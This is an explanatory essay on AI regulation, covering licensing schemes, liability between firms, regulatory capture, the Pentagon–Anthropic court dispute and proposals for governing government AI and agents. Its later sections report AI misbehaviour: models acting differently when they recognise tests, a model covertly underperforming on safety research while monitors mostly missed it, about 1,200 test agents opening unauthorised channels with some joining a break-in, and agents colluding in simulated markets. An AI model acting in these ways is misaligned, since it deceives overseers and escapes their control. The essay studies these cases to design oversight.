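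In this model, each developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million, a developer that passes can earn $100 million, and one that fails earns nothing. If an unsafe system passes at most 10% of the time, its developer can expect to earn at most $10 million, which would only cover the fee, so it has nothing to gain by entering. The developer of a safe system that passes 60% of the time can expect to earn $60 million, so it enters.

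This works only if an unsafe system's chance of passing is no higher than the fee divided by the most a developer can earn with a licence. If a successful AI system can earn $100 billion, a $10 million fee requires a test that unsafe systems pass at most once in 10,000 attempts. Few safety tests are likely to be that reliable, so the regulator would have to charge far more or cap what developers earn.

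Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable set of licences exists if and only if the patterns of test results defined as "unsafe" form a closed, convex set. A system's pattern gives the probability of each possible test result. "Convex" means that any random mixture of unsafe patterns is also unsafe, and "closed" means that the set includes its own boundary.

Many sensible-looking rules fail the condition. Suppose a system must refuse more than 70% of dangerous chemistry requests and more than 70% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all of the chemistry requests but only 60% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse. Both models are illegal on their own, but a developer can legally offer a service that sends each request to one of them at random, because it refuses 80% of each kind. The developer has not improved either model, and someone who wants help with hacking can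 keep asking until model A complies.

The regulator can close this loophole by banning every mixture of banned models, which in this example means requiring the two refusal rates to average more than 85%. But that would also fail an honest developer whose single model refuses 80% of both kinds. This model obeys the original rule, but its test results look exactly like those of the mixture. So the regulator has to let in some cheats, shut out some honest developers or change the rule. Singh and colleagues also demonstrate the loophole in a simulation, where a regulator checks a provider against three banned patterns one at a time and licenses an equal mixture of all three.

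Their guarantee assumes that developers know whether their systems comply and want to maximise expected profit. A developer that cared more about staying ahead of its rivals than about profit might enter the market at a loss. The guarantee also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in public use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will look compliant and the fee won't keep it off the market.

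### Putting the duty on the wrong company

A developer can also undermine a rule without lying. Many AI products have two makers: a *generalist*, which develops a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for a use such as medicine and deals with the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

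In their model, the generalist first chooses how much to invest in the system's performance and safety, and the specialist then adds to both. The firms share the revenue. This example leaves out performance and uses invented numbers. Each point of safety brings in $2 million, which the firms split equally. Adding *x* points costs a firm *x*²/20 million dollars, so each extra point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each firm adds 10 points, because each further point would cost more than the $1 million it brings the firm. The product then has 20 points of safety, and each firm earns $20 million, spends $5 million and keeps $15 million.

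Now suppose that a law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 18 points. The generalist adds nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to reach 18 anyway. It receives $18 million and spends nothing, so it makes more than the $15 million it made before. The specialist must add all 18 points at a cost of $16.2 million, and keeps only $1.8 million. The product ends up with 18 points instead of 20.

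| Rule | Safety (points) | Generalist's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Specialist must reach 18 | 18 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Generalist must reach 20, specialist 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The last row follows from another of their results. Each firm normally stops at 10 points because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the benefit. If the law requires both firms to do more, each gains from the other's effort, and both can end up richer. Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful effect occurs only when the standard is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without it, and never when it binds only the generalist.

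The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish any firm that falls short. A badly placed standard does more harm when firms are dishonest. The specialist in the example makes $1.8 million by complying. If it added its usual 10 points of safety and faked the other eight, it would make $5 million, even if customers paid only for the real safety. The law would therefore give the specialist a strong reason to lie, even if the generalist were honest. If the specialist did lie, the product would have 10 points of safety, half of what it had with no rule.

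### Each rule against each kind of dishonesty

The ratings below are judgments about the rules as governments or scholars have written them. The exception is the second row, which combines a high assurance level with the method that worked in Gujarat.

| Rule | Developer hides evidence | Developer picks a friendly examiner | Developer builds to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under the White House Accord | Weak: the law gives the auditor no right to see anything | Weak: the company hires the auditor, and its board receives the report | Weak: there is no common method |
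| Audit at a high assurance level by an assigned auditor | Fairly strong if the auditor can search the records | Strong if the body that assigns auditors is honest | Moderate: the auditor can study ordinary use |
| Incident reporting | Weak unless outsiders can sample the records | Little effect | Fairly strong: incidents in real use reveal what tests missed |
| Protection for employees who speak up | Moderate: one informed employee may be enough | Moderate: staff can expose a sham audit | Moderate: staff may know how the company trained the model |
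| Compulsory regulatory market | Depends on the private regulator's access | Weak unless the government penalises missed faults | Moderate if better detection pays |
| Opt-in certification | Depends on the certifier's access | Moderate if the government will withdraw licences | Weak: a high score may be enough |
| Entry fee and licence tied to test results | Fairly strong: the developer must prove compliance | No protection: the model assumes an honest regulator | Stops mixtures of banned models, but fails if a model recognises tests |
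| Weak safety standard for the specialist alone | Weak: it rewards faking | No protection | Weak: the generalist can do less and leave the work to the specialist |
| Strong safety standards for both firms | Works only if the regulator can measure safety | No protection | Works only if the measure reflects real use |

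## Which AI rules survive a government that misuses its power?

A government that can stop a dangerous AI system can usually stop a safe one too. Officials could block a critic's model while approving an ally's, or declare a safety emergency and take over a company's technology. If the law denies them these powers, a dishonest developer can keep selling a system that officials have good reason to fear. Governments also buy AI for their own use, and an official with a tireless and obedient AI system may no longer need the cooperation of people who would object.

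### Do safety rules mainly protect large companies?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that AI safety rules invite regulatory capture even when the people who call for them are sincere. It relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans reduced competition. In R Street's account, the Baptists of AI are safety advocates, and the bootleggers are established developers who want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1% of a company's annual revenue of $20 billion but all of a start-up's annual revenue of $20 million.

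R Street adds that officials depend on the industry to explain its own technology, which helps companies shape the rules. Competition also gives large developers a plausible motive to capture their regulators. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. However, this isn't evidence that any AI safety law has protected large developers from competition.

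R Street would leave much of the work to insurers and to private bodies that compete to set standards. It expects a body that vouches for unsafe models to lose its credibility and then its customers. But in Gujarat, many of the most reputable auditors scaled back because factories wanted lenient ones. Insurers have a better incentive, since they pay when they are wrong, but no insurer has enough capital to cover a catastrophe.

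Having no rule can also favour large companies. Customers who can't test a model's safety tend to buy from a company they have heard of, and a start-up with a safer model has no easy way to prove it. The largest developers also have the most influence over voluntary standards. A law can exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does by applying many of its duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although a small company may also build something dangerous. A government that wants to favour or punish a developer doesn't need a safety law, because it can use its power as a customer.

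### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

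That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the reasons on each side. Anthropic said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

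The department didn't want a supplier to hold a veto over lawful military decisions. One official said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time before making any exception. The department also objected when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

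On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

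In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond the statute. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. She also noted that a senior official told Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close here" on a contract. But she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim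 and said the department was free to choose its suppliers.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that the law applies regardless of a supplier's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's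 "noble intentions".

The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It held that the department had given the company prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

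A supplier's good intentions mattered in one case but not the other because the two laws are worded differently. The difference in wording doesn't explain the disagreement about free speech, although the California case also covered the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The 2018 Act designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it. The California court's permanent injunction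 against the other designation also remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### Limits on the government as a customer

If the officials in such a dispute sincerely fear that a product will fail in combat, they need to be able to stop using it quickly, including where contractors have built it into weapons and networks. If they instead want to punish the supplier for criticizing them, they will want the widest ban available, because the department's own purchases may be a small part of the supplier's income.

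| Power | Official who fears the product will fail | Official who wants to punish a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying the product | Can protect the department's own systems | Can withhold the department's own business |
| Keep it out of contractors' defence work | Can also protect systems that contractors build | Can take away more of the supplier's customers, but only for defence work |
| Ban contractors from all dealings with the supplier | Gains almost no extra protection | Can threaten most of the supplier's income |

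Suppose a supplier earns $100 million a year from the department, $300 million from contractors' defence work and $2 billion from the same contractors' other business. An official who can only stop the department's purchases can threaten $100 million of that revenue. If the official can also ban the product from defence work, the threat grows to $400 million, and a ban on all the contractors' dealings with the supplier raises it to $2.4 billion. A supplier facing that threat might agree to almost anything, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether its "voluntary" promises, such as those in the White House Accord, were really voluntary.

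An honest official would therefore lose very little without the power to ban all dealings. Laffont and Tirole's narrow mandate also restrained a captured regulator by removing one of its tools, but it raised the price of water even under an honest regulator. The California ruling comes close to imposing this limit on bans, since Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers but found that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on unrelated business.

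The government's control over contractors' defence work is harder to limit. An honest official shouldn't have to prove that a supplier is malicious before removing a product that might fail in battle, so there is a good case for a test that ignores the supplier's motives. But AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some tasks. If that counts as manipulation, a hostile official could find grounds to act against most developers and pursue only the critics. The law could make such selective enforcement harder by requiring the department to publish its standard for refusals and apply it to every supplier.

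Courts can also examine the official's motives, as Lin did, but her ruling relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Hegseth. A more discreet official with the same aims would leave much less evidence.

A right to be heard in advance protects suppliers only if courts enforce it. According to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the appeals majority treated missing steps as harmless because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, officials could skip a hearing whenever nothing said there would have changed their minds. Lin, applying the other law, held that the department's procedural errors were not harmless.

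### Proof before a court

While a court decides whether a government action is lawful, one side has to bear the harm caused by the delay. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case was pending. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion therefore took effect months before the court had decided whether it was lawful.

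A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would reverse this for safety regulation. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

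Such a rule would stop an official from shutting down a critic's model on a pretext, if the courts are honest and the government obeys them. But it would constrain an honest regulator just as much. Early evidence that a model is dangerous may be weak, the developer may hold most of it, and the risk may not look imminent until it is too late to prevent the harm.

A compromise would let the regulator halt a model for 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless a court extended it. Suppose a halt costs $10 million a day, or $140 million in total. Suppose also that an honest regulator orders a halt when there is a 30% chance that the model would do $10 billion of harm, and that the extra time gives a 50% chance of finding and preventing that harm. Each honest halt then prevents $1.5 billion of harm on average, for a net gain of $1.36 billion, while each abusive halt wastes $140 million.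 Under these assumptions, the power is worth having unless more than about 90% of halts are abusive.

If the possible harm is only $1 billion, an honest halt gains $10 million on average, and the power to order halts does more damage than good once about 7% of them are abusive. A designer could therefore allow temporary halts for possible catastrophes but require proof before a halt for ordinary defects. The law would also have to forbid a second halt based on the same evidence, or a hostile official could renew the order every two weeks. Even one halt could seriously harm a critic if the official timed it for the week of a product launch.

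### Asking the legislature before the government uses AI

Limits on regulation don't stop a government from misusing its own AI systems. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the research institute LawAI, argues that government employees act as a check on the president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, must obey the law and can be prosecuted, so some will resist an abuse. An AI system could do the work of a whole department without fearing prison or caring about its reputation.

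In one of LawAI's examples, a system combines data the government has lawfully collected, such as camera footage and mortgage applications, to look for crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could use it to prosecute opponents and ignore crimes by allies, and each prosecution might look justified because the crime was real.

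LawAI proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use a system for one of them, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would then vote on an ordinary law allowing only that system. Congress would give advance approval to testing and to narrow systems that are unlikely to displace many officials.

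The main objection is that Congress is too divided to do this well. LawAI concedes the problem but thinks that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous. If Congress deadlocks now, the president can use a surveillance system unless an existing law forbids it, whereas under the proposal the system would stay off. An honest government would therefore lose some valuable tools, perhaps including one that finds victims of trafficking.

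The proposal protects people least when the president's party controls both houses of Congress and its members vote together. LawAI would give Congress its own AI research office with separate staff for the majority and the minority. The minority's experts could explain to the public what the system would do, though they couldn't block a vote. Approval could also expire after a fixed period, so a new government wouldn't inherit the system indefinitely.

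Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. But federal prosecutors work for the president, who can also issue pardons, so the problem of who enforces the rules remains. The penalties may deter companies more than officials, because a company has to worry about being prosecuted under the next administration.

### Building knowledge before granting powers

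*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on building the ability to regulate well. Winter and Bullock think that AI could soon change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows which dangers it will bring, and that a competent agency takes years to build. A government that waits for a crisis is likely to regulate harshly and badly. Detailed rules written too early can also fail. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

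Good scientists on staff are a great help to an honest regulator and less help to a dishonest one, whose excuses they may contradict. But Winter and Bullock also want governments to have flexible legal authority and better access to information, and the next government inherits both. Its officials could pass one developer's secrets to a rival, or use what they know about a model to seize it.

Winter and Bullock say a policy would be worth its price even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, because a 5% chance of improving such an important transition is so valuable. That calculation treats wasted money as the only downside. If there is also a 2% chance that a later government will use the new capacity to do harm, the policy is worth adopting only if its benefit would be at least 40% as large as that harm, even if the policy costs nothing.

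Laboratories and salaries for experts give officials little power to misuse, but authority to take control of a company's models gives them a great deal. A legislature could pay for the laboratories and experts now and require a separate vote before any official gained emergency powers.

### Can an AI system refuse a government's orders?

If a government replaces its soldiers and clerks with AI, the AI might refuse some illegal orders, as those people could have. *Law-following AI* agents are designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods. Supporters also want the law to require this design in some settings, particularly in government. LawAI supports the idea but warns that every law has gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them.

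A government may also do serious harm lawfully, or first change the law to allow it. The Pentagon asked Anthropic only for lawful uses of Claude, so a model that followed only the law would presumably have complied.

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To decide whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether its holders gained it fairly and use it openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can check it.

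OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on people's instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the October 2026 version rests on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

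Each company can rewrite its own document or train a different model for a particular customer. Anthropic's constitution covers only the models the company offers for general use, and the government has its own models, called Claude Gov. The two courts described the limits on these models differently. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce them. The appeals majority found that Anthropic could enforce contractual restrictions through training.

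A government that dislikes one model's refusals can buy a different model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. Refusals would restrain a determined government only if every capable supplier built them in, and that would probably require a law. Under the appeals ruling, a supplier that builds them in voluntarily risks exclusion from defence work.

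A model that decides for itself which orders are legitimate may use that discretion in secret. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

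An AI model that secretly underperforms could ruin an honest government inspector's investigation as easily as a tyrant's. When a model refuses openly, a supervisor, court or journalist can ask whether the refusal was right, and an honest official can give the work to somebody else. A law could therefore permit models to refuse, but require developers to test for covert underperformance and agencies to record every refusal.

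### Rules for agents with unknown values

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that training can guarantee what an AI agent values. Even if each agent is aligned and behaves well alone, several together may drift into a harmful arrangement. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore govern agents from outside, with public rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties that give them a reason to comply whatever their goals are.

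Groups of AI agents can escape the limits on each one. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to learn about the tests.

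In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested external rules in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran rival firms and decided how much of each of two products to make. Earlier research found that agents in this position often divide the market, with each firm taking over one product, even though nobody tells them to and they can't talk to each other.

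The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six combinations of models. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then fines, then suspension. Agents could regain good standing by behaving well. The program could impose only the penalties listed in a public document, and it recorded every action in a permanent log.

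Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without rules but only 5.6% of runs with enforcement, and average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban made no reliable difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this ban a "constitution", but it was only text in the agents' instructions, so we can infer little from this result about documents that developers such as Anthropic use in training.

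The penalties work whether or not an agent has a conscience. Like a fine on a company, they only have to be large enough, given the chance of being caught, to cancel out the gain from colluding.

The method still depends on what agents want. Fines mattered to these agents because they were trying to make money, but an agent with another aim might accept a fine as a cost, as a malicious official might. The scale also measures only how far the firms divided the market, so two firms that cut production to raise prices while sharing each product equally would score 0. An average of 1.8 is also close to the level the paper labels "moderate" collusion.

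A government that adopted this system for its own agents would write the rules and run the program, so it could leave out any rule against spying on opponents or switch the monitoring off. Törnberg recommends that authority over AI agents stay open to challenge, with recorded decisions, independent appeals and an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. Appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent, so a government should not choose all the people who hear them. A law could also require a copy of the log to go to people the president doesn't control, such as the minority staff of the research office that LawAI wants Congress to create.
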